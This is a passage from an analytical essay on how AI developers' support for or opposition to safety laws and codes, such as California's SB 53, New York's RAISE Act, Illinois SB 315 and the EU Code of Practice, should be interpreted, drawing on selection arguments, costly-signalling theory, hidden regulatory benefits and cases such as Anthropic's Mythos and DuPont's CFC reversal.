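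Anthropic's position changed with the bill's text. In July 2024 it offered to support the bill if legislators amended it, and called safety frameworks "a reasonable burden" for companies that could afford to train such models. Legislators adopted many of its amendments and left out many others. In a letter of 21 August, Anthropic (2024) told Governor Newsom that the new version's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but that it was not certain. The letter's subject line gave only the bill's number and author, without the customary "support" or "oppose". Newsom vetoed the bill.

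This is the clearest comparison in the record because it involves one company's positions on one bill, taken only weeks apart. Little except the bill's text changed in that time, and Anthropic became more supportive as the text moved closer to what it had asked for.

A year later California passed SB 53, a lighter law built around the frameworks that companies had already promised. Anthropic endorsed it and said it would "formalize practices" that Anthropic and many other frontier companies already followed. In a California State Senate press release, Wiener likewise described the bill as codifying the companies' voluntary commitments. By its supporters' account, then, the law added little burden for the leading companies. After the legislature passed it, Meta called it a step in the right direction.

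OpenAI opposed SB 53 even though it already had a framework, which is odd if companies accept any proposal that requires little of them. It may have been concerned about burdens that don't appear in the bill. If California passed a law, other states might pass different ones, and a company would have to comply with all of them. Someone who reads only the bill may therefore underestimate what a company thinks it would lose.

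New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act began as a stronger bill. While legislators were considering it, the AI Alliance, an industry group that includes Meta, wrote to their leaders strongly opposing it. The legislature passed the bill in June 2025, and NetChoice, another technology lobby, then argued for a veto in *Gov. Hochul Should VETO the RAISE Act*. Jack Clark, who leads Anthropic's policy work, also criticized the bill. Governor Kathy Hochul proposed scaling it back after the industry lobbied her, and signed it in December once legislators had agreed to her changes, according to Ha (2025), in *New York Governor Kathy Hochul signs RAISE Act to regulate AI safety*. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) reports that a requirement for outside audits was dropped during months of negotiations that the industry heavily influenced.

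By July 2026 OpenAI was praising New York's law. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, its head of global affairs, Lehane (2026), named the law alongside California's as part of a common baseline for the country. Counting only this approval would miss the stronger bill that the industry had fought. Selection can therefore happen while a rule is being negotiated, before any company accepts or rejects the final text.

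Illinois offers the best evidence against the view that developers support only proposals that ask little of them. In early July 2026, Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, which requires the largest developers to hire an independent auditor every year. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) calls this a significant new obligation that neither California nor New York imposes. Much of the technology lobby fought the bill, but OpenAI and Anthropic supported it, according to the Daily Herald. The bill required more than California's SB 53, which OpenAI had opposed.

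In April, OpenAI had backed another Illinois bill, SB 3444, that would have shielded developers from most liability for catastrophes. Gabriel Weil, a law professor, told Fortune (2026) that in return the bill imposed "a very weak requirement". A company's support for a bill that gives it so much protection and requires so little is almost no evidence of whether the bill would make anyone safer.

The European Union's Code of Practice is different because companies must obey the EU's AI Act whether or not they sign the code. Signing gives them a recognised way to show that they comply. In *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the European Commission promises signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, added that they could expect lighter scrutiny and smaller fines. The cost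 of signing is therefore the cost of following the code minus the cost of proving compliance another way, which may be negative for some companies.

The European Commission lists 21 companies that signed the whole code. This number overstates support for the code's safety rules, because the chapter on safety and security applies only to the few companies with the most advanced models. The others could accept that chapter without taking on any obligations under it. Of the companies it clearly applies to, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the whole code. xAI signed the safety chapter but not the chapters on transparency and copyright. That choice is more informative than signing everything, because it suggests that xAI found the safety rules more acceptable than the other two chapters.

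Meta refused to sign any of the code. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, complained of legal uncertainties and of measures that went far beyond the Act, as quoted in Bloomberg's *Meta Says It Won’t Sign EU’s AI Code, Calling It Overreach* (2025). With the invented rates above, a refusal raises the probability that a proposal is strong from 33% to 58%. But five competitors had signed the same text, so Meta's refusal may be better evidence of how much the code would burden Meta than of how strong the code is. Meta also remained subject to the Act. The EU's AI Office gained the power to enforce the Act's rules for general-purpose models on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests for information three weeks later, according to Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

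| Measure | Supported or signed | In between | Opposed or refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California, 2024 (vetoed) | Elon Musk of xAI | Anthropic | Google, Meta, OpenAI |
| SB 53, California, 2025 | Anthropic | Meta | OpenAI |
| RAISE Act, New York, as first passed in 2025 | – | – | Anthropic's policy chief (critical); trade groups for Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft |
| EU Code of Practice, 2025 | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI | xAI (safety chapter only) | Meta |
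| SB 315, Illinois, 2026 | Anthropic, OpenAI | – | Much of the rest of the technology lobby |

As the content of the rules changed over these two years, models also became more capable, more companies wrote frameworks, and each new law changed how much the next one would add to a company's burden. Once a company had to publish a framework in California, a similar duty in New York added little. OpenAI's shift between 2025 and 2026 may partly reflect this, and need not mean that it changed its mind about regulation.

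### The case for weak rules

A rule that requires little may still be worth having. Salib (2025) made this case in *For AI Safety Regulation, a Bird in the Hand* in June 2025, when no American state had a law aimed at AI catastrophes. He was answering writers who took such catastrophes seriously but opposed SB 1047 and the RAISE Act. They objected that the bills used vague terms, that state officials lacked the resources to enforce them, and that small companies would suffer. Salib replied that nearly any law is open to the same objections. He argued that rejecting a decent bill makes sense only if someone can describe a better one and has reason to think legislators will pass it, and he saw no sign of either.

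He also regarded the light touch of these bills as a strength, because they let companies choose the precautions that did the least harm to innovation. He expected that if one state passed a sensible law, others might copy it.

This is roughly what happened, and thirteen months later three states had such laws. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found that bills in Michigan and Massachusetts shared these laws' main priorities, and that a possible federal bill was also drawing on them. Illinois restored the audits that New York had dropped, which fits the idea that weak laws lead to stronger ones. In an older example, the postwar trade agreement let a country that lost a dispute veto the ruling against it. Governments gave up that veto when they created the World Trade Organization, as their cuts in trade barriers became deeper. Downs and colleagues doubted that the deeper cuts would have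 been possible otherwise.

Weak rules can also produce information. If companies must publish their test results and report serious incidents, legislators are more likely to learn of a danger in time to respond.

The main worry is that a first step may become the last, because legislators who have passed one AI law may feel that they have dealt with the problem. Lehane praised the shared core of the state laws, including audits, but warned against "policy creep" beyond it and said that states should leave highly technical reviews to federial experts. A company that argues this way is treating the shared core as close to the most that states should require. Psychologists have tested whether people who agree to a small request become more willing to agree to a larger one, with mixed results. The record in AI law is too short to show whether a first law leads to stronger ones. One state strengthened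 the common model, and another weakened its own bill before it took effect.

Advocates of a weak rule can accept the whole argument about selection and still defend the rule by showing that it does some good and doesn't crowd out a better one. But the argument does count against anyone who cites the companies' support as proof that the rule does a lot of good.

### When the cost is known

An acceptance counts as a statement against interest only if it burdens the company, and according to the selection argument it probably didn't. Which argument should prevail depends on how well the observer can judge the burden without relying on the acceptance.

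Under the threshold rule, a company accepts a proposal if its gain in reputation (*R*) plus the value it places on the added safety (*V*) is at least the cost (*C*). Suppose an observer can tell from the text that a proposal would cost a company $50 million, and believes the company would gain at most $10 million in reputation. If the company accepts, the observer can infer that it values the added safety at $40 million or more, and so presumably thinks the proposal would work. If the observer doesn't know the cost, acceptance might mean that the company values the proposal highly, or only that the proposal is cheap.

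Suppose that half of each kind of proposal in the same 600 are sound. The company still accepts 90% of weak proposals, 40% of medium ones and 5% of strong ones, but within each kind it accepts sound proposals more often than unsound ones. Suppose also that a sound weak proposal prevents 1 unit of harm, a sound medium one 5 and a sound strong one 20, while unsound proposals prevent none.

| What the observer knows | Sound proposals accepted | Unsound proposals accepted | Chance of soundness after acceptance | Expected harm prevented, before → after |
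|---|---|---|---|---|
| It is weak | 95 of 100 | 85 of 100 | 53% | 0.5 → 0.53 |
| It is medium | 60 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 75% | 2.5 → 3.75 |
| It is strong | 9 of 100 | 1 of 100 | 90% | 10 → 18 |
| Nothing about its strength | 164 of 300 | 106 of 300 | 61% | 4.3 → 2.1 |

If the observer already knows the proposal's strength, the company's acceptance is very good evidence that a strong proposal is sound, but only slight evidence that a weak one is. If the observer doesn't know its strength, acceptance still raises the chance that the proposal is sound from 50% to 61%, but it halves the harm the observer should expect the proposal to prevent. This happens because accepted proposals, though sounder on average, are also much weaker. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox.

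Even if the observer knows roughly how much the proposal would require of the developer, its acceptance may lower the amount of harm they should expect it to prevent. Suppose the observer can rule out that the proposal is weak, but can't tell whether it is medium or strong. Acceptance then raises the chance that the proposal is sound to 77%, but lowers the expected harm prevented from 6.25 units to 5.3.

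Observers can judge fairly well how much SB 53 asks of companies, because its supporters described it as mostly a record of what companies already did. Anthropic's endorsement is therefore weak evidence that the law is sound. Support from OpenAI and Anthropic for the Illinois law is better evidence, because its text requires audits, which are a new expense. It would be better still if the law demanded more. The auditors will check companies against the companies' own standards, and the duty to hire them begins only in 2028. That duty applies only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so the maximum fine for a first violation, $1 million, is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue.

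A company's lawyers can compare the burden of signing the EU code with the burden of the alternatives, but outsiders mostly can't. Voluntary frameworks are even harder to judge, because many of the commitments that Stelling and colleagues graded are too vague for outsiders to estimate their burden. The last row of the table applies to those vague commitments, and a company's willingness to make them is a reason to expect less from them.

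## Costly signals: when adoption separates sincere developers from the rest

A vague commitment requires almost nothing of a company, so an insincere company can make one as easily as a sincere one. To tell whether a developer is sincere, an observer needs to find an act that a sincere developer would take and an insincere one would not. Economists and political scientists call such an act a costly signal, and they have worked out fairly precisely when one is possible.

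### Cheap talk

Cheap talk is a message that is equally easy to send whether or not it is true. It can carry some information if the sender and the receiver want similar things. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel calculated how much in *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982). In their model, an expert who knows a fact sends a cheap-talk message about it to a listener, who then chooses an action. The expert would prefer a somewhat different action from the one best for the listener.

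Suppose a regulator must decide how much testing a new AI model needs, on a scale from 0 to 100. The developer knows the right amount but always wants 10 points less. If the regulator believed the developer's number, the developer would report 10 points too few. A regulator who expected this would add 10, so the developer would subtract 20, and so on until the regulator could learn nothing from an exact number.

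A less precise message can still be credible. If the model is equally likely to need any amount of testing from 0 to 100 points, the developer can credibly say whether it needs more or less than 70, and the regulator then requires 85 or 35, the middle of each range. A developer whose model needs exactly 70 wants 60, which is 25 points from either requirement, so it has no reason to lie. But a developer that wants at least 25 points less than the regulator does will always send whichever message leads to less testing, so the regulator learns nothing from it.

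### The separation condition

Michael Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973) showed how a costly signal can make a claim believable. In his model, employers can see how much education an applicant has, but not how productive the applicant is. Education doesn't make anyone in the model more productive, but productive people find it easier. In his example, a productive worker is worth 2 to an employer and an unproductive one is worth 1. Suppose employers pay 2 to anyone with a certain degree and 1 to everyone else. Getting the degree takes effort equivalent to 0.75 in pay for a productive person and 1.5 for an unproductive one. The degree raises pay by 1, so only productive people get it, and employers are right to trust it.

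A safety commitment can work in the same way. As in the threshold rule, let *R* be a company's gain in reputation, which here comes from seeming sincere. A company adopts the commitment if *R* at least covers its cost, so adoption separates sincere companies from insincere ones if:

cost to the sincere company ≤ *R* < cost to the insincere company

Suppose *R* is $10 million. Adoption would cost a sincere company $6 million and an insincere one $15 million, because the insincere company would have to delay products it had planned to rush out. The sincere company would gain $4 million by adopting and the insincere one would lose $5 million, so only the sincere company adopts.

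If companies can drop the commitment later without penalty, the insincere company can sign, collect the reward and leave before the rule delays anything, so its cost falls to $2 million. It gains $8 million, twice as much as the sincere company, and both sign. Observers who understand this will trust the signature less. If half of the companies are insincere and the reward therefore falls by half, to $5 million, the sincere company loses money by signing while the insincere one still profits.

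The difference between the two costs is what separates the companies. Making the rule more expensive for everyone doesn't help:

| Cost to the sincere company | Cost to the insincere company | Who adopts if the reward is 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 15 | Only the sincere company |
| 6 | 2 | Both |
| 9 | 11 | Only the sincere company |
| 9 | 9 | Both |
| 40 | 40 | Neither |

If a commitment costs every company the same amount, even $40 million, no company will adopt it for the sake of its reputation unless the reward is large enough, in which case they all will.

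Companies' costs vary, so adoption never perfectly separates sincere companies from insincere ones. If the reward covers the cost for 80% of sincere companies and 20% of insincere ones, sincere companies are four times as likely to adopt. An observer who thought a company was 50% likely to be sincere should raise that to 80% after it adopts.

Lang et al. found that low-cost signals sorted people by cooperativeness better than high-cost ones. Their four preregistered studies, with 1,440 Americans, used a game in which groups competed for resources and each member decided how much to contribute. People who chose to send a costly signal were more cooperative, and groups made up of them would have won most of the contests. The effect disappeared when the experimenters assigned people to signal, which suggests that a safety framework reveals less about a company once the law requires it.

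### Why a rule might cost a careful developer less

A careful developer may already employ people who can run the tests a rule requires. It expects auditors to find fewer problems, and it considers part of the expense worthwhile because it cares about the harm itself. To comply with the same rule, a careless developer would have to hire the staff, fix whatever the auditors found and postpone releases. Adopting a rule can therefore be a good signal of sincerity even if compliance is easy for a sincere developer, as long as it would be much harder for the others.

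But costs can differ for reasons unrelated to how much a company cares about safety. A $2 million audit is trivial for a company that earns billions and a serious expense for a start-up, so willingness to pay for audits might separate rich companies from poor ones. If nobody enforces the rule, adopting it can even cost a sincere company more than an insincere one, which can announce that it has adopted the rule and skip the tests.

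The separation condition also assumes that both companies value trust equally. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) doubt this for states. They argue that a state that plans to exploit a future advantage gains more from appearing harmless until then, and so will match any upfront sacrifice an honest state would make. A developer that planned to cut corners might be in the same position if trust kept regulators away until it had built a lead.

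### Four ways to pay

In 1997 the political scientist James Fearon distinguished two ways in which states make their threats believable: sinking costs and tying hands. In *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (2020), Quek noted that these differ in when the sender incurs the cost and whether it depends on what the sender does later. Combining these two differences gives four mechanisms, which Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner applied to AI in *Decoding Intentions* (2023), a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET).

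| Mechanism | When the sender pays | Effect of keeping its word | AI example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sinking costs | Now | None | Building facilities to test models |
| Instalment costs | Later | None | Years of outside verification |
| Tying hands | Later | It avoids the cost | A public promise to test models |
| Reducible costs | Now | It recovers some or all of the cost | Investing in models whose workings people can interpret |

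Sincere and insincere companies pay the same sunk cost, so it separates them only if the sincere company values the purchase more. A testing facility might qualify, because a company that intends to test its models will use it. Pure sunk-cost signals are rare, at least among states. *Do States Really Sink Costs to Signal Resolve?* (2024) found almost no clear-cut cases in the mainstream research on international relations.

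A weakness of instalment costs is that the sender may stop bearing them. A developer that announces five years of outside verification can dismiss the verifiers after one year unless a contract or penalty prevents it.

Tying hands is designed to burden insincere companies more than sincere ones, because only a company that breaks its word incurs the penalty. An insincere company won't sign if the expected penalty, which is the penalty multiplied by the chance of being caught, is greater than the reward. If the reward is $10 million and the penalty is $40 million, a 20% chance of being caught makes the expected penalty $8 million, so the insincere company signs. A 30% chance raises it to $12 million, and the company doesn't sign. For most voluntary commitments, the penalty is bad publicity, and vague wording makes a breach hard to prove.

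With reducible costs, a company also benefits from keeping its word. Patell and Guest discuss escrow, in which a party hands over assets and forfeits them if it breaks a promise. A developer could deposit $50 million with a neutral third party and lose the money if it released a model without the promised tests. Patell and Guest consider escrow speculative for states, and a company's version would need a clear promise and someone to judge whether the company had kept it.

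Even a perfect signal of a company's intentions shows only what it intends now. Those intentions can change as leaders leave or change their minds, which Patell and Guest call the type shift problem. A company may sincerely promise to pause dangerous development and later drop the promise, as Anthropic did.

### Sanctions and the freedom to refuse

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models what happens when companies can punish each other for breaking safety promises. It uses evolutionary game theory, in which strategies that do well spread because others copy them.

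In the model, two companies race for a large prize. Safe development costs extra and moves at a speed of 1. Unsafe development moves at a higher speed, *s*, but has a probability *p* of ending in a disaster that wipes out the unsafe company's gains. If the prize is large enough to outweigh everything else, two safe companies do better than two unsafe ones when:

*s* × (1 − *p*) < 1

But an unsafe company that races against a safe one takes the whole prize if it avoids disaster, so each company is tempted to cut corners. Safe development tends to spread by itself only when:

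3*s* × (1 − *p*) < 1

If unsafe development is 1.5 times as fast as safe development, both companies are better off being safe once the risk of disaster exceeds 33%, but safety spreads on its own only above 78%. Han and colleagues call the range between those figures the dilemma zone.

In the next version of the model, companies can promise each other to develop safely. The promise takes effect only if both make it, and either the other company or an outside institution can then slow down a company that breaks it. A company that refuses to promise can take risks without punishment. In the simulations, adding promises generally produced more safety in the dilemma zone than punishment alone. It also allowed risk-taking when the danger was low, which blanket punishment often suppressed. But when punishing a cheater slowed the punisher as much as the cheater, some companies promised safety and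 then broke the promise.

The model is more optimistic than the record of AI commitments justifies. It assumes that companies can see when a rival cuts corners. It also assumes that a disaster harms only the company that took the risk, so the level of risk that suits the companies could be far too high for everyone else. The simulations also give a reason not to condemn every company that declines to sign. At the highest levels of risk, the most common strategy was to develop safely without promising anything, because the danger alone was enough to deter companies from cutting corners.

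### What receivers make of a costly signal

A signal can separate sincere senders from the rest and still fail because the audience ignores it. *Are Costly Signals More Credible?* (Quek 2016) reports three experiments on this problem, and *Rationalist Causes of War* (Quek 2013) describes their design in detail.

Two of the experiments used a game in which a sender and a receiver want the same prize. The computer secretly makes each sender either a fighter, who will fight if challenged, or a bluffer, who won't. Every sender threatens to fight, and can make the threat costly by giving up 2 points. The receiver then decides whether to challenge the sender or stay out.

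A bluffer earns 2 or 3 points from a free threat and 0 or 1 from a costly one, so a bluffer always does better with a free threat. A fighter earns 8 points if a costly threat scares the receiver off, but only 4 if the receiver challenges a free one. In theory, therefore, only fighters should make costly threats, and receivers should stay out whenever they see one. Quek ran the game once with 339 American adults online and for three rounds with 64 students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT).

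| | Online | MIT laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Fighters who paid | 30% | 49% |
| Bluffers who paid | 11% | 10% |
| Receivers who stayed out after a costly threat | 55% | 71% |
| Receivers who stayed out after a free threat | 51% | 56% |

Fighters were several times as likely to pay as bluffers, though most fighters still didn't. Receivers responded much less, and neither difference in their behaviour was statistically significant. The 15-point difference in the laboratory could still be real, since 96 decisions are too few to rule it out.

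When online receivers saw a costly threat, staying out earned them 6 points and challenging earned an average of 4, because the threat had a 75% chance of coming from a fighter. Nobody had told them this probability, and 45% challenged anyway. The third experiment was a survey about a country that threatened war and mobilised its army. People found the threat no more credible when they read that the mobilisation was very costly than when they read that it was not.

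In Quek's later study of all four mechanisms, 1,707 American adults read about a similar threat and rated from 0 to 6 how likely the country was to carry it out. The cost of the signal was 0, 2 or 10, where 10 meant extremely costly.

| Mechanism | No cost | Low cost (2) | High cost (10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sinking costs | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Tying hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Instalment costs | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
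| Reducible costs | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

A low cost made the threat more credible only if the country could recover the cost by carrying out the threat. This may explain the earlier results, since the games also used a cost of 2. For every mechanism except instalments, a high cost made the threat significantly more credible than no cost did. Comparing the mechanisms with each other is risky, because the threat with no cost is the same in every row, yet its rating varied from 3.11 to 4.45, presumably because of the wording.

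If regulators and the public react like these participants, a developer that makes a modest sacrifice for safety will get little credit for it, and so has less reason to make one. But regulators who follow a company for years may be better at noticing such sacrifices than participants who read a few sentences about an imaginary country.

### OpenAI's system card and Anthropic's delay

*Decoding Intentions* compared how two developers released their models. OpenAI published a system card, a document describing a model's risks and how the company tested for them, when it launched GPT-4. Anthropic held back its chatbot, Claude, until another company had released a similarly capable product. The report explained that Anthropic wanted "to avoid stoking the flames of AI hype" (quoted in Orland, 2023). It classed the revenue Anthropic gave up as an instalment cost and treated the delay as a more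 convincing signal than the system card. According to The Decoder's *Sam Altman's short-lived ouster from OpenAI was boardroom power struggle*, the report also criticised the hype around OpenAI's ChatGPT and the "race to the bottom" in safety that ChatGPT may have started.

The separation condition gives some support to this comparison. A system card takes staff time, which any large developer can spare, whereas a delay would most hurt a company that cared only about winning customers. But outsiders can't easily distinguish a company that is holding back a finished product from one whose product isn't ready. The delay also fits poorly with the report's definition of a costly signal, under which the sender is penalized for backing down, because Anthropic lost the revenue whether or not it stayed cautious afterwards.

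Toner was on OpenAI's board when the report came out in October 2023. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, reprimanded her for it and tried to remove her from the board, according to New York Times reporting summarised in The Daily Beast's *Sam Altman Sought to Oust OpenAI Board Member Before Firing*. In November, she and other board members dismissed him. He returned within days after employees threatened to leave en masse, and Toner resigned. In a later interview covered by Fortune (2024), she accused him of repeated dishonesty, so the report was probably only one part of a wider conflict.

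ChinaTalk's *Helen Toner Takes the Reins at CSET* reported that Toner has since become the head of CSET. According to Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT*, Amodei has said that Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT appeared and lost the lead in consumer AI by waiting. He has an obvious interest in telling the story that way, but it is plausible that Anthropic lost the lead because it waited.

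Anthropic's delay in releasing the first Claude was not a reliable guide to what it would do next. After it released Claude 3 in 2024, contributors to the online discussion *Anthropic AI made the right call* argued about whether it had broken an informal promise not to advance the frontier of AI capabilities. Some said senior staff had privately given them the impression of such a promise, but nobody could produce a quotation. Whether or not Anthropic had made the promise, the money it lost by delaying the first Claude gave it no reason to delay Claude 3.

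### Signals that companies don't choose

Outsiders may have learned something about OpenAI from Altman's reprimand that they did not learn from its system card. Rosenstock (2023), in *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics*, uses "beneficence signaling" for all the ways developers can convey that their technology is good for society. Companies can't choose which of their actions carry this information, because observers can draw conclusions from anything a company visibly does and from what it leaves undone or unsaid.

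On this account, an ethics statement signals good conduct only if companies that publish such statements behave better than companies that don't. What the company meant by it is a separate matter. Rosenstock warns that people who confuse the two will treat any doubt about a signal as an accusation of dishonesty, when the sender may have had no particular intention.

Signals can also lose their meaning once companies learn what observers reward. If regulators treat a long system card as a sign of care, careless companies will write them too. This is a reason to look at conduct that companies have not yet learned to stage, such as how quickly they report an accident or how they treat employees who object to a release. Rosenstock also points out that companies can send signals that require little of them without changing their behaviour, but more demanding signals may leave a careful company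 unable to compete.

### When restraint is also marketing

A company can profit from an apparent sacrifice if the publicity is worth more than the sacrifice costs. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic published a 244-page system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not intend to release to the public. University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap* explains that Anthropic considered the model's cybersecurity abilities too advanced for a broad release. Anthropic gave selected partners access through Project Glasswing so they could strengthen their defences before other developers built similar models.

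Holding back a model as too dangerous to release is expensive, because developers recover much of the cost of training in the few months before competitors catch up. But calling the model too dangerous also advertises how capable it is. Karpf's *The Mythos Deferral* reports that Project Glasswing's partners included Apple, Google, JPMorgan and Microsoft, and that Anthropic committed $100 million in credits to the project. Free credits cost Anthropic money, but they are also a common way to win business customers.

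Anthropic's leaders had seen this approach at OpenAI, which withheld the full version of GPT-2 in 2019 and released the model in stages over the rest of the year. According to Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, Amodei led the research team that built GPT-2, and Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, made the public case for withholding it.

Publicity raises the reward for sincere and insincere companies alike, but adoption still signals sincerity if the total reward is less than what adoption would cost an insincere company. For example, if adoption costs a sincere company $6 million and an insincere one $15 million, and the reward is $10 million, only the sincere company adopts. Another $3 million from publicity doesn't change that, but another $6 million raises the reward to $16 million, and both adopt. Sincere companies also have budgets, so the complaint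 that Anthropic kept only the promises it could afford isn't enough to show that it was insincere. A critic needs to show that an insincere company could have afforded the same promises.

An insincere company probably could have restricted access to Mythos too. Even a developer that cared nothing for safety would worry about lawsuits and government anger if customers used its model to break into banks. A few months later, OpenAI first released its GPT-5.6 models only to a small group of trusted partners, after pressure from the US government, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). Stratechery's *Anthropic’s Safety Superpower* raised the cynics' question of why Anthropic went on to release another model, Fable, if Mythos was so dangerous, and why it fought a government that was restricting AI as the company had seemed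 to want. But it found Anthropic's actions understandable.

If 60% of sincere developers and 40% of insincere ones would have withheld Mythos, the likelihood ratio is 1.5, which raises an observer's confidence that Anthropic is sincere from 50% to 60%. Tech Trenches also reports that an unauthorised group used a contractor's account to gain access to the model on the day of the announcement. That is evidence that Anthropic's plan was unsound, but not that Anthropic was insincere.

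Anthropic's dispute with the US Defense Department earlier that year is better evidence of sincerity. Patell and Guest note that the department had made awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI with a ceiling of $200 million. Anthropic refused to let the department use Claude for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance. Atlas Daily's *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge, Says It Will Race Rivals*, citing Axios, reports that the department then cut its use of Claude and labelled the company a "supply chain risk", and that OpenAI announced its own deal within hours.

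The refusal may have won Anthropic some admirers, but a company that wanted only publicity could have found easier ways to get it than quarrelling with its own government. OpenAI's deal suggests that not every developer would have made the same sacrifice, although OpenAI may have obtained terms that the department never offered Anthropic.

It is less clear that Anthropic knew the consequences when it refused. It may have expected to lose a contract but not to be labelled a risk, and a consequence that a company doesn't foresee is no evidence of what it was willing to accept. According to Savine's *Anthropic's Last Brake Disconnects*, an order from Trump on 27 February gave the company six months before it faced exclusion from federal work. Any refusal to change its terms after that date would be stronger evidence than the first, because by then Anthropic knew what it stood to lose. Even so,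 it would be evidence only about those two limits on military use. Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause during the same dispute.

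## Hidden benefits: when a rule helps the company it restricts

Statements against interest and costly signals are evidence only if the company gives something up overall. But a rule can cost a company money every year and still leave it better off, because the rule also affects its competitors, critics and customers.

The threshold rule needs another term to allow for this:

accept if *R* + *V* + *H* ≥ *C*

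As before, *R* is the company's gain in reputation for being careful, *V* is the value it places on the added safety, and *C* is the cost of complying. *H*, the hidden benefit, is whatever the company gains from the rule's other effects. An observer who ignores *H* will overestimate *V*. In the earlier example, a company accepted a proposal that would cost it $50 million and gain it at most $10 million in reputation, so it seemed to value the added safety at $40 million or more. But if *H* is $45 million, the company might have accepted even if it thought the rule would do nothing for safety.

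Hidden benefits come mainly from rules that burden competitors more heavily, keep away a stricter rule or protect the reputation of the whole industry.

### Raising rivals' costs

In 1983 the economists Steven Salop and David Scheffman described how a company can profit by raising its competitors' costs, even if its own costs rise too. Suppose a new rule requires every company in an industry to employ a compliance team that costs $10 million a year. A large company that sells 100 million units a year pays 10 cents per unit, while a small one that sells 5 million pays $2. Some small companies raise their prices or close, and the market price rises by 50 cents. If the large company sells as much as before, it gains 40 cents per unit, or $40 million a year. With steady sales, it profits from the rule whenever the price rises by more than its own cost per unit.

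A rule can favour large companies, but it can also favour a company that already owns the technology the rule requires or employs people who can do the required tests.

Companies rarely ask for a rule on these grounds, and they may not need to. Bruce Yandle, an economist who had worked for the US Federal Trade Commission, explained why in his 1983 article "Bootleggers and Baptists". His example was American laws that closed liquor shops on Sundays. Baptists supported these laws for moral reasons. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, benefited because their legal competitors had to close for the day. The Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to pass the laws, and the two groups never had to meet.

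The bootleggers would have wanted the law whether or not Sunday drinking did any harm, so their support was no evidence either way. The two roles are harder to tell apart in AI, because a company's leaders can sincerely fear a catastrophe and also expect to profit from a rule meant to prevent it.

### Heading off a stricter rule

A company may also accept a mild rule to avoid a harsh one, which economists call preemption. Suppose a voluntary programme would cost a company $20 million and a law would cost it $100 million. If the programme reduces the chance of the law from 40% to 10%, it saves the company $30 million on average, which is $10 million more than the programme costs.

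This may still be a fair deal for the public. John Maxwell, Thomas Lyon and Steven Hackett modelled preemption in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (2000). In their model, companies first decide how much to restrain themselves. The public then decides whether to organise politically, which is expensive. If it does, it competes with the companies to influence a law.

A simplified version with invented numbers shows how both sides can gain. Suppose a law would be worth 100 points to the public, but campaigning for it would use up 40, leaving 60. If the companies volunteer measures worth 65, a campaign would add only 35 points and still use up 40, so the public doesn't campaign and keeps the 65. Measures worth less than 60 would not have stopped the campaign. So if preemption succeeds, the public is at least as well off as it would have been after campaigning.

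This holds only if people judge the voluntary measures correctly. If they believe the measures are worth 65 when the true value is 20, they will not campaign, and will end up 40 points worse off than if they had. The companies must also keep to the measures once the threat has passed. Even when both conditions hold, the public may gain little. If a campaign would cost 90 points, the companies can prevent it by offering measures worth just 10.

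AI safety frameworks don't clearly meet the first condition, because many are too vague for outsiders to value. They don't clearly meet the second either, because companies can rewrite them.

### Protecting the industry's reputation

Customers and legislators often can't distinguish careful companies from careless ones, so an accident at one company hurts the others. Suppose a competitor's accident would cost a company $500 million in lost business, and an industry-wide rule would reduce the yearly chance of such an accident from 10% to 4%. The rule would then save the company an average of $30 million a year. The company saves this money only if the rule prevents accidents, so its support is some evidence that the rule is sound.

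A rule can also protect an industry by reassuring customers, who may assume that a product is safe because a government agency oversees it. If a company is sued, it may be able to tell the court that it followed the agency's instructions. A company can expect both benefits whether or not the rule makes anything safer.

### DuPont and the ozone layer

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are chemicals that manufacturers once used in refrigerators, aerosol sprays and foam. In the mid-1970s DuPont owned more than half of the American capacity to produce them and nearly a quarter of the world's. Maxwell and Briscoe (1997), in *There's Money in the Air*, traced how the company came to support a ban. (This is James Maxwell, a different author from the John Maxwell of the preemption model.)

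In 1974 two chemists proposed that CFCs were destroying the ozone layer, which protects people from ultraviolet radiation. DuPont promised to stop making CFCs if credible research showed a significant threat, but it opposed restrictions in the meantime. It helped pay for a $3–5 million research programme. A spokesman warned that the industries involved contributed more than $8 billion a year to the American economy and employed over 200,000 people.

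Consumer pressure and a federal ban ended most use of CFCs in American aerosols, and American producers lost an estimated 20% of the world market. They had too many factories, and the price of CFCs, adjusted for inflation, didn't rise for more than a decade. DuPont had identified some possible substitutes, but it stopped funding the research in the early 1980s because customers would not pay more for them while CFCs were still on sale.

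British scientists discovered the Antarctic ozone hole in 1985, and the threat of regulation returned. The following year, DuPont's scientists concluded that growing production would significantly deplete the ozone layer. In September 1986 the company announced that it supported international limits.

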